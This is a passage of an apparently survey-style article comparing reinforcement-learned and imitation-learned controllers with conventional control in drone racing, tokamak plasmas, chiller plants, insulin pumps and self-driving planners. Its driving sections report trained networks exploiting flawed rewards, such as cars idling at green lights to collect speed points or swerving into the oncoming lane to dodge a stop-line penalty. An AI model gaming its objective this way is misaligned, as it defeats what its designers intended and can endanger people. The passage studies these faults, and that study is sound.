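They first gave RL the MPC's own task of following the time-optimal trajectory, with the same cost function and weights, and trained the network until it stopped improving. The MPC still optimised this objective better, with a lower average tracking cost than the network on both the nominal and the realistic model. Both controllers performed poorly on the realistic model.

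They then kept the RL algorithm fixed and changed only the objective, with no domain randomization in either case. The network trained to follow the trajectory failed on the realistic model, while the one trained on progress towards the gates passed through every gate with low lap times.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the plan has the drone accelerate from rest at full thrust and cover 10 metres in a given time. If a weak battery reduces the acceleration by 5%, the drone covers only 9.5 metres, and the tracking cost penalises the half-metre gap. The drone has no more thrust available, so the MPC can close the gap only by taking a shorter path round the next bend, closer to the frame of the gate. The gate-progress reward doesn't depend on a planned schedule, so a late drone flies on to the next gate without having to catch up. The networks' learned estimates of future reward fit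 this explanation. Under gate progress, positions near the edge of a gate scored low, whereas under trajectory tracking the score depended on the distance from the planned state.

The network's advantage is therefore real but indirect. Song and colleagues write that classical optimal-control methods cannot optimise the gate-progress objective, which is neither linear nor convex. An MPC also plans only a short way ahead, while RL optimises before the flight and can take the whole lap into account. Still, conventional control could achieve part of the gain. Contouring control, which is also an MPC, succeeded in 76% of runs on the nominal model, against 44% for trajectory tracking.

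For the real drone flights, the training simulator randomly varied drag and thrust and included the delay measured on the drone. The comparison of objectives without this randomization was done only in simulation, so it is unknown how much of the 85% came from the objective alone.

### When both controllers get the same help

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier comparisons between RL and geometric control, a standard method for drones. A geometric controller works in two stages. It computes the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its path, then the tilt that would produce that acceleration. Each stage uses gains like those of a PID controller, without the integral term. The geometric controller in the study had eight gains to set, while the neural networks had about 276,000 weights.

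They found three ways in which researchers had helped the network more than its rival:

- Training optimises the network for a numerical objective, while engineers had often set the gains by hand until the drone flew well enough.
- The network had often trained on the task of the test. The gains often came from hovering, which is easier to tune and risks fewer crashes.
- The network often received the upcoming points of the path. Many versions of the geometric controller left out the terms that use this information, though they are part of the original method.

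Kunapuli and colleagues removed all three differences. An automatic search tuned the conventional controller's gains on the same reward and tasks as the network, and both controllers received the next ten points of the path. They ran 1,000 simulated trials of each version, in which a drone with a rigid arm had to move the arm's tip along a winding curve. The position errors were as follows.

| Controller | Position error (root mean square) |
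|---|---|
| Network, with upcoming path | 0.117 m |
| Geometric, automatic tuning, with upcoming path | 0.136 m |
| Geometric, hand tuning, with upcoming path | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, automatic tuning, without upcoming path | 0.318 m |
| Geometric, automatic tuning, integral term instead of upcoming path | 0.350 m |
| Network, without upcoming path | 0.406 m |

The best network's error was 63% smaller than that of the geometric controller with an error of 0.318 metres, but 14% smaller than that of the best geometric controller. Information about the upcoming path affected the error far more than the type of controller did, and without it the network did worse than the geometric controller.

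On a drone without an arm, the network's lead over the geometric controller was somewhat larger. Its errors were 0.119 metres in position and 0.27 radians in heading, compared with 0.158 metres and 0.48 radians for the geometric controller. With the arm, the geometric controller had a smaller heading error than the network, 0.40 radians compared with 0.49, and received slightly more reward.

These averages do not show how the error changed over time. After a large disturbance, the network brought the drone back towards the path faster but left a small error. The geometric controller took longer but reduced the error to zero. A short test therefore favours the network, while a long one favours the geometric controller.

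Catching a ball requires fast reactions. With 0.79 seconds until the catch, the network caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.53 seconds they caught 100% and 49%, and with 1.99 seconds 99% and 97%. The geometric controller works from the drone's centre of mass and has no direct measurement of the arm's tip. A network restricted to the same information still caught 72% of the fastest balls, so the missing measurement does not seem to explain the geometric controller's misses. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect its two-stage structure instead. Song and colleagues had likewise traced the weakness of their MPCs to the division of control into planning and tracking stages.

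The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues let the controller choose the path, so a better objective could help. Kunapuli and colleagues prescribed the path, which removed most of that freedom, and the network kept its lead only when the drone had to react quickly.

The second study was done entirely in simulation, but one of its results suggests that a network trained in a simplified simulator may perform poorly on a real machine. When the simulated motors responded with a realistic lag, a network trained without the lag had a position error of 0.86 metres. Training with the lag reduced the error to 0.16 metres, the lowest in the comparison. The geometric controller was less affected by leaving out the lag, with an error of 0.23 metres when its gains were tuned without the lag and 0.18 metres when they were tuned for it.

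### Shaping a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The coils also shape the plasma, and a controller must adjust them many times a second to keep it in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to command all the coils according to an operator's high-level objectives. A 2023 talk of the same title explains that they trained the networks in a simulator based on the equation for the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic force. The team then ran the networks on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland.

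In the tokamak experiments, the networks directly set the voltages of the coils' power supplies. According to a conference abstract on the experiments, they achieved several target plasma shapes, including elongated plasmas, "negative triangularity" (a reversed D-shaped cross-section) and "snowflake" configurations, named after the pattern of the magnetic field. According to the abstract, this was the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak.

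The paper claims that training could reduce the considerable effort control engineers normally spend on designing a controller for each new plasma shape. The experiments establish that a controller trained in simulation can hold a real plasma in unusual shapes. Showing that it holds them better than a conventional controller would require running both on the same shapes and comparing the errors. Even if the errors were equal, reducing the design effort would be useful because physicists want to try many shapes.

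### Cooling large buildings

A chiller plant uses chillers, cooling towers and pumps to cool the water that carries heat out of a large building. A set of fixed rules, the "sequence of operations", determines which of these machines run and at what temperatures and flow rates. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a learned controller against such rules from Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. They ran the tests at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

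From 50 measurements and 12 possible settings, their networks predict how much energy the plant will use and whether 24 measured quantities will stay within their limits. A program uses these predictions to choose the settings. Every five minutes it samples 100,000 permitted combinations and discards those with a predicted violation. From the rest it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. Occasionally it tries a less certain combination in order to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the program only recommends targets for the existing controllers to follow, and that it hands control back to the old rules if it finds no safe action.

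Weather and the number of people in a building affect energy use far more than a modest improvement in control would. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated the learned controller and the fixed rules day by day for three months at each site. They excluded data from the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. It broke the limits on measured quantities about as often as the fixed rules.

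The learned controller achieved part of the saving by sometimes running the cooling towers harder than the rules would have. The towers then used more power, but they supplied the chillers with colder water, which saved more than the extra power the towers used.

Trane had tuned the rules before the trials, so RL might save more in a typical building. But the savings were smaller when it was hot and the load was high, because the machines were running near capacity and the controller had few choices. The trials took place as the seasons changed, so the average savings could differ over a year that includes a full summer. The trials also did not compare RL with MPC. Luo and colleagues preferred RL because MPC would need a detailed physical model of every building, but comparing RL with fixed rules cannot show whether that modelling effort is a good reason to avoid MPC.

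The line between RL and MPC is blurred here, because predicting the results of many possible settings and choosing the best resembles MPC with a learned model. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to one that Google had used to cool its data centres. The economics survey does not count the data centres as a confirmed case of RL, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. It does count the two buildings, but as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

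Luo and colleagues also found a fault that ordinary tests of prediction error would have missed. The old rules always chose the same settings in a given situation, so the historical data contained little variation in the settings. Networks trained on these data predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all, which made such networks useless for choosing between settings. The engineers detected the fault by changing one setting at a time, for example the chilled-water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what they expected from physics.

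### Insulin pumps and the cost of computing

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller. Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia developed a model predictive controller (MPC) for this purpose and trained a neural network to reproduce it. The protocol for their trial, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), specifies a randomized crossover design, in which every participant uses both controllers, to test safety and feasibility.

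*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes a trial that compared a neural network with the algorithm it copied. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent 20 hours with each controller at a hotel, keeping to their daily routines as far as possible. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm, a difference of about 12 minutes in 20 hours. The network's advantage is that it needed one sixth of the computing and could run on the small processor inside a pump. Nobody expected it to control glucose better than the original.

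A second trial, reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a smaller network in six adults living at home, who spent one week using it and one week on their usual treatment. The network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Average glucose fell from 168 to 161 mg/dL. This improvement cannot be attributed to replacing an MPC with a network, because the trial compared the network with the commercial systems used in usual care, not with the MPC.

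The review's figures on single doses are more useful for judging how closely the network copies the original algorithm. In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small automatic doses differed from the original's by less than 0.0317 units of insulin. No dose differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. An engineer would still want to examine the remaining 1%, which is about three doses a day at one dose every five minutes.

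The racing network of Song and colleagues needs about 76,000 multiplications per command. At 100 commands a second, that is 7.6 million multiplications a second, which is little for a modern processor. Needing less computation than a model predictive controller matters in an insulin pump or a small drone, but it would hardly matter in a chiller plant, which needs one decision every five minutes.

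A network can also work alongside a model predictive controller instead of replacing it. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used a network to detect meals that the patient had not announced and recommend insulin doses for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false. A false detection is a safety risk because it can lead to a dose of insulin for food the patient has not eaten. But engineers can count these errors and limit the size of the dose, which is harder when a network controls the whole treatment.

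### How rare a failure a trial can reveal

These trials measure average performance well, because every run adds information about the average. In the comparison with MPC, the network's lap times on the real drone varied by about 0.15 seconds, so 15 laps are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.08 seconds, or 1.5% of a lap.

The same 15 laps provide much weaker evidence about crashes. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This stays above 5% as long as p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n. A failure rate of up to 18% per lap is therefore compatible with 15 laps without a crash. Laps within one flight also share a battery and a state of repair, so they are not fully independent. Counting the five flights instead gives a limit of 45% per flight. For the 50 successful runs on the realistic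 model, the limit is about 6% per run, and it applies only to the simulated drone.

Such limits can hide serious harm in a medical trial. If a controller gave a dangerous overdose in 2% of 20-hour sessions, a trial of 15 sessions would have a 74% chance of including no overdose.

Comparing two small failure rates takes even more runs. If a conventional controller fails once in 1,000 runs and a network once in 500, the network fails twice as often. But in a trial of 200 runs each, there is a 55% chance that neither fails, and the one with the better average performance would then look better.

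More runs give better evidence about a controller only if it stays the same between them. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day and fixed software faults during the trial. Their controller ran on alternate days for three months, so the trial tested about 45 versions at each site, each for one day.

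## Driving experiments on tasks that are hard to specify

In the trials on drones, chillers and insulin pumps, engineers could state the goal as a number, such as lap time, energy use or hours in the target range. City driving has no such number. A good driver arrives in reasonable time, hits nobody, obeys the law, keeps passengers comfortable and doesn't hold up other people, and these aims often conflict.

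### Passing a double-parked van

Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's only lane on a two-way street. If the car follows the rule "never cross the centre line", it stays behind the van until the van's driver returns. An exception for parked vehicles requires a way to tell whether the van is parked or is the last vehicle in a queue at a traffic light.

A cost function has the same problem. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point and crossing the line adds 20. If the van is in a queue that clears in 15 seconds, waiting adds 15 points and the car correctly waits, but if the driver will be gone for ten minutes, waiting adds 600 and the car correctly passes. The function gives the right answer only if the planner has an accurate estimate of how long the van will stand there. People judge this from hazard lights, an open door or an empty road ahead of the van.

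Oncoming traffic complicates the decision further. If passing takes six seconds in the opposite lane, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so an engineer might require a gap of 100 metres. On a busy street, that gap may never come. A human driver edges out, watches whether the oncoming driver slows down, and then goes or pulls back. The right action depends on the other driver's reaction, which depends on what the passing car does. Merging into dense traffic poses the same problem.

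Engineers can still write rules for such scenes, and rules make faults easier to find. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making*, a 2023 paper on a motion planner with logical rules, points out that after undesirable behaviour engineers can tell which rule failed and explain why. The objection is that the list of rules keeps growing. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) accept that rules work well for regular driving but doubt that scenario-specific rules can cover the variety of rare situations.

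### The case for copying drivers

People pass double-parked vans every day without being able to explain how, but a recording of their driving contains the decision. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) made this case in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* with PilotNet, NVIDIA's camera-to-steering network. Its only training signal was the human driver's steering angle, and it learned to detect useful features of the road without labels for lane markings.

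Bojarski and colleagues argued that such a system should eventually drive better than a chain of separately designed parts, because training improves all the parts for the final result "instead of optimizing human-selected intermediate criteria". For example, an engineer who tunes a lane detector has decided that lane markings are what matters, which may be wrong on a street where everyone drives around a van.

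The network had nine layers. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes five layers designed to extract features from the image and three to act as a steering controller, but notes that training leaves no sharp boundary between the two functions. The network output the inverse of the turning radius, a value that is zero on a straight road. It controlled only the steering, so it could follow a road but not decide whether to wait behind a van.

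### What sixty days of driving did not teach

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tested whether copying expert drivers would work in harder scenes. They worked at Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, and had recordings equal to about 60 days of continuous driving by such drivers. They also made the task easier than NVIDIA's. A separate perception system drew a map-like view from above, showing lanes, traffic lights and the intended route, with other road users as boxes. The network used this view to plan the car's path for the next two seconds, and a conventional controller followed that path.

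Plain copying was enough for stop signs, red lights and lane following, but not for passing a car parked at the side of a two-way street. In 20 simulated versions of that scene, with different roads and starting speeds, the plain copy hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. It also never recovered when Bansal and colleagues started it away from the lane centre on the approach to a bend.

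One fault arose because the network received the car's recent motion as an input. In the recorded driving, an expert who is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to brake when it has just been braking, without using the sign. Once it drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start braking. The developers removed the past motion from half of the training examples to force the network to use other cues.

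They then went beyond copying in three steps. First, they added artificial recovery examples, in which the car was up to half a metre off its path and pointed in a wrong direction. Second, they added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. Both of these versions still crashed about half the time in the parked-car scene. Third, they switched off the copying objective for a random share of the examples, so that only the penalties counted for those examples. The final network collided in two of 20 runs and passed the parked car in the others. Some of the 20 runs began too fast for any driver to pass safely.

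The final network also drove a real car and handled stop signs and turns, but Bansal and colleagues called it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". It was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations, for example when it tried to overtake a slow vehicle. The researchers expected merging and other highly interactive scenes to require trial and error in simulation, which they left for later work.

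### A simple rule ahead of learned planners

Comparing neural-network planners directly with rule-based ones requires many scenes and a common score, both of which the nuPlan simulator provides. It builds 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and gives every planner the exact positions of other road users. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average for progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties. Causing a collision, leaving the road or making no progress usually reduces the score for the scene to zero.

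Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used this score on 1,118 scenes. Their simplest rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), published more than twenty years earlier. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration

dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. The engineer chooses a, v₀, s* and δ by hand. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap has shrunk to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car no longer accelerates.

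Dauner and colleagues extended this rule to a planner called PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the one with the best score. This is close to MPC with a very small set of candidate plans.

The table gives closed-loop scores in two kinds of traffic. In recorded traffic, the other vehicles repeat their original paths regardless of what the car does. In reactive traffic, they follow the IDM rule. The open-loop score measures how accurately a planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds.

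| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| Replay of the human's drive | human | 94 | 80 | 100 |

IDM drove better than every learned planner, and PDM-Closed led by about 20 points. Part of that lead comes from the design of the test. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and in reactive traffic the other vehicles follow the same rule it is built on. But plain IDM doesn't use such a scoring function, and it still beat the learned planners, even in recorded traffic. The comparison covers only learned planners of that time, all trained to forecast a human's path.

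### Why accuracy on recorded drives misleads

PDM-Open, the planner with the most accurate forecasts, receives only the lane centre and the car's own motion as input. It has no information about other road users, so it cannot brake for them. Its forecasts are still the most accurate because human drivers mostly continue in their lane at about the same speed. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian during three seconds of a ten-minute recording, a network that never brakes for pedestrians is wrong for only 0.5% of the recording, even though those seconds matter most for safety.

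An open-loop test also resets the planner to the human driver's position after every forecast, so errors cannot compound as they do in a closed loop. In one scene from Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open forecast the human's lane accurately, then extrapolated its own small errors and left the road.

The open-loop score can penalise good driving as well. In the same scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human. It stayed safely on the road and got a high closed-loop score, but its open-loop score was poor because its path was far from the human's. When the researchers lowered IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

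Bansal's team had found the same conflict at Waymo five years earlier. Their network trained only to imitate human drivers predicted the driving in unaltered recordings more accurately than the final network did, but it drove much worse.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked planners by the average of both closed-loop scores and the open-loop score. The winner among 25 teams combined PDM-Closed with a neural network. The network changed only the part of the planned path beyond two seconds, which the simulator's controller never used. In the benchmark version, the network raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole path, the score in reactive traffic dropped from 92 to 58.

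### Planners trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains the network in a closed loop, so it avoids the mismatch between forecasting and driving. Jaeger and colleagues trained a planner called CaRL with the reward

rₜ = RCₜ · Πpₜ − T.

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each factor p is 1 while the car meets a condition such as keeping to the speed limit, and smaller when it doesn't. A collision or other major violation ends the run. T is an extra penalty of 1 for collisions and red lights. Completing the whole route yields only 100 points, so the car cannot earn more by lingering.

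On the same 1,118 nuPlan scenes, CaRL came close to the rules:

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 104 ms |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.6 | 89.7 | 237 ms |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | 14 ms |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | 138 ms |

CaRL was the best of the purely learned planners, and the gap to PDM-Closed had shrunk from about 20 points to 1.5. It did not reverse the 2023 result, and Jaeger and colleagues do not claim that it did.

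The experiments also used CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns and staged dangers. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. On 36 routes of one to two kilometres, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73, CaRL 64 and the best imitation planner 62. Two earlier planners trained by reward scored 22 and 7. PDM-Lite had unrealistic help, because it received the type and settings of each staged danger in advance and had special rules for some of them. CaRL drove 31% faster on average but completed only 82% of the route, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite.

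GigaFlow, which learns by self-play, is the stronger challenge to rules. In self-play, copies of one network control all the road users and learn from their interactions. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The training used no human driving data. The developers randomly varied the weights of the reward terms between road users, so the simulated traffic included cautious drivers as well as some who ran red lights.

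Cars trained through self-play learned to merge without any merging rule. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car merged reliably in 100 repetitions of the test.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that one GigaFlow network beat the best previous planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. Those planners included hand-designed ones such as PDM-Closed, which Dauner's team published in 2023. PDM-Closed scores over 92 out of 100 on nuPlan, so GigaFlow's lead over it there must be less than eight points. GigaFlow scored 92 on CARLA's Longest6 routes, but this can't be compared with CaRL's 64 because CaRL was tested on a revised version with surrounding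 traffic two to three times faster.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) independently tried the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks scored at most 23 on Longest6. The networks were about a tenth of GigaFlow's size, and the better one trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. Others cannot yet easily match GigaFlow's performance, but the result doesn't refute GigaFlow because the scale was so different. The better network lost most of its points at red lights and stop signs and by failing to complete routes. Its collision rates were broadly similar to GigaFlow's.

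Rule-based planning still leads in the direct comparison with CaRL, and the claim that a learned planner has overtaken it rests on tests that GigaFlow's developers ran themselves.

### From rules to rewards and data

Developers of learned planners still have to specify good driving. In imitation learning, they do much of this through the training data. Bansal's team at Waymo removed long standstills and motorway driving from the recordings, decided how far the artificial examples should depart from the expert's path, and gave each artificial example a tenth of the weight of a real one. NVIDIA's developers added images that simulated the car off-centre or at an angle, paired with steering commands. Bansal's team also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road, which were effectively rules.

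In reinforcement learning, the reward specifies the task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on driving. At least 13 used reward shaping, which means they rewarded behaviour thought to lead to good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, rather than only results. One reward penalised lane changes. Knox and colleagues object that this discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

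An example with invented numbers shows how the fault arises. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each lane change and 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. A man is staggering along the kerb, and the next lane is free. Moving over and back adds 2 points, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of hitting him by more than 2 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the car stays in its lane, where the expected penalty is only 1 point. In a thousand such encounters, it would avoid two thousand lane changes and hit about ten people.

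Knox and colleagues recommend finding this indifference point, here 2%, and comparing it with the risk people accept. An engineer could lower the point to 0.002% by raising the collision penalty to 100,000. But if the half-trained car still hits someone in one drive out of 5,000 and earns 10 points for arriving, it loses an average of 20 points per drive to collisions, more than it earns, and scores best by never setting off. Dropping the lane-change term is simpler, provided the reward measures what made lane changes undesirable, such as collisions and discomfort.

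Trained networks have exploited similar faults. Jaeger and colleagues tested an older CARLA reward that gave the car points at every step for driving at the desired speed, which was zero at a red light. Some networks learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again and they could earn more easy points. With 256 simulated steps in each batch of training data, the older reward led to a driving score of 34, compared with 21 for a simpler route-based reward. With 1,024 steps per batch, the scores were 2 and 38, and the network trained with the older reward had learned not to drive at all on many routes.

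Sisask's team in Tartu found another loophole when they penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane. Swerving accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest were violations only under CARLA's definition, which also counts a car that has already crossed the line when the light changes.

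Some driving behavior is as hard to specify in a reward as in a rule. The Tartu reward had no term for giving way. In 63 tests where two cars met at a junction, they never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. At crossings, the network stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general algorithm to determine whether a car has given way at a stop line. They suggest adding human driving data to self-play, but developers would then have to choose which recordings to use again.

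Learning saves some specification work. GigaFlow's reward has terms for reaching the goal, collisions, lane position, traffic signals and harsh movements, but none that describe how to merge. The network learned to merge without such a term, though the engineers still had to decide which results to reward or penalise and by how much.

### Limits of the simulators

Simulators let researchers test two planners on identical scenes and inspect every failure, which is impossible in road trials. They are good at exposing faults such as the red-light loophole. A high score is harder to interpret, because simulators use different criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while the nuPlan score leaves out red-light violations, rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

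A planner can also top a benchmark without the skill that motivated the use of learning. PDM-Closed never changes lanes and shifts sideways by at most a metre, so a van that fills the lane would stop it. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempts to change lanes in nuPlan often led to collisions, which carry a high penalty.

The other road users are the weakest part of the simulation. In nuPlan's recorded traffic they don't react to the car being tested, and in reactive traffic they are unrealistically passive. The human driver's recorded path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed, because the surrounding vehicles no longer behaved as they had in the recording. *SHRED* (2026) points out that pedestrians and cyclists in GigaFlow's training move by the same equations as cars.

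Self-play also teaches each driver to expect partners like itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that networks trained this way may behave unpredictably among people and fail to coordinate with them. Something like this happened to the Tartu network in CARLA, in a scene much like the one with the van. It pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both it and the oncoming vehicle braked, and neither did anything to resolve the standoff. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to keep the policy trained by self-play close to a reference policy that imitates people.

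A safety figure can change greatly depending on what controls the other cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for GigaFlow in traffic made up of its own copies. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. In Waymax, where simpler programs control the other cars, GigaFlow had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Its developers judged five of them avoidable and the network's fault, and blamed the rest on the simulated traffic or on scenes that began with a collision. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the total distance was under 4,410 kilometres, or at most about 880 kilometres per avoidable collision. These scenes include many merges and difficult turns,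 which makes them harder than average driving. Neither this figure nor the 3 million kilometres is an estimate of a crash rate on the road.

All the planners in these comparisons also received the positions of other road users from the simulator or from processed recordings, rather than detecting them with the car's own sensors. Jaeger and colleagues write that CaRL has not yet been shown to transfer to real cars. The Tartu team want to put their network on the road, but plan to train it with hidden objects and faulty detections first.

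## Experiments that change the conditions after training

A controller that performs well under one set of conditions may fail under another. To measure this, experimenters train a controller, change the conditions, and compare its performance before and after. A heavier load or a slower motor changes the plant. Dim light or a shifted camera changes the sensor readings. For a self-driving car, a new town or an unusual driver changes neither, but creates situations missing from the training data. A drop in performance is a disadvantage of learning only if a conventional controller would have lost less under the same change, and many of these experiments did not test a conventional controller.

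### A different plant

During training, a network's weights adjust to how strongly the plant responds to each command. If the load later doubles, the same command may have half the effect, but the network keeps issuing commands suited to the lighter load unless its inputs reveal the change. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that standard RL can be biased towards the model used in training. Xu and Tran (2025) give a similar warning in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, based on their work on networks that balance a pole on a cart. MPC also uses a model that can be wrong, but the survey notes that MPC often performs well anyway, and that robust versions can plan for a range of errors.

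The size and direction of the change matter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested learned controllers on a pendulum and a simulated drone at 0.7 and 1.3 times their original mass. A safety mechanism used the original mass to predict the next state and intervened when necessary. It intervened in 30% of steps with the lighter pendulum, because the pendulum swung faster than predicted, and in 5% with the heavier one. With the drone, it intervened in at most 0.2% of steps at either mass, because the drone's safety margin was 9 degrees, compared with 1.9 for the pendulum. A fixed linear-quadratic controller that had failed on the pendulum at its original mass succeeded at 1.3 times that mass, so the heavier pendulum was easier to control.

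Conventional controllers can also fail badly when the plant differs from their model. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) simulated a two-joint arm whose inertia and motor lag differed from the model in its MPC. The standard controller often came close to an obstacle or hit it. The trajectory-tracking MPC in the drone race failed under realistic aerodynamics, while the network did not. These experiments do not support a general rule that learned controllers are more fragile than conventional ones when the plant changes.

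### Tiny differences at the start

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the plant as it was and changed only the starting state, by a minute amount. They measured how fast two nearly identical runs separate. If the initial gap is d₀, the gap after t steps is roughly

dₜ = d₀e^(λt),

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. When λ is negative, the runs converge. When it is positive, they separate exponentially until the gap is as large as the range of the motion allows. If they stay within that range, the motion is chaotic, and nobody can predict it far ahead from an approximate measurement.

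One study trained three RL algorithms on seven simulated tasks and measured λ, the exponential rate at which small differences in state grow, over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms produced stable loops and the third, Dreamer V3, produced weak chaos. All three produced chaos with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed its motion after 50 steps. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was about 0.16, so a gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps.

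Two runs may differ in motion but perform equally well, for example by putting different feet forward and covering the same distance. But the total reward also varied considerably with the size of the initial disturbance, so some tiny changes reduced performance.

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, attribute part of the chaos to the reward. The reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training does not directly reward keeping the limbs in step with any particular pattern. They take the best run of the trained controller as a reference and continue training with a reward for returning to it. For a humanoid trained with SAC, a common algorithm, λ fell from 0.19 to 0.003 and the task reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A gap of 0.0001 would then take about 2,700 steps to reach 1, compared with 48 before. Results with another algorithm,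 PPO, were mixed. On one walking task, λ rose slightly and the reward fell from 961 to 904.

The remedy may have a drawback when the plant changes. Controllers that followed a fixed reference had this problem in the drone race, and the humanoid tests did not change the plant.

The 2024 experiments compared the networks only with a controller that did nothing, for which λ was zero. This is a poor comparison because an uncontrolled walker just lies on the floor. Walking may be sensitive to small disturbances under a hand-designed controller too. The results therefore show that good average reward can coexist with chaos, but not how much of the chaos comes from learning. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) found stable, non-chaotic behaviour in a trained pendulum controller, which agrees with the results on simple tasks.

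### A moved camera and a different starting pose

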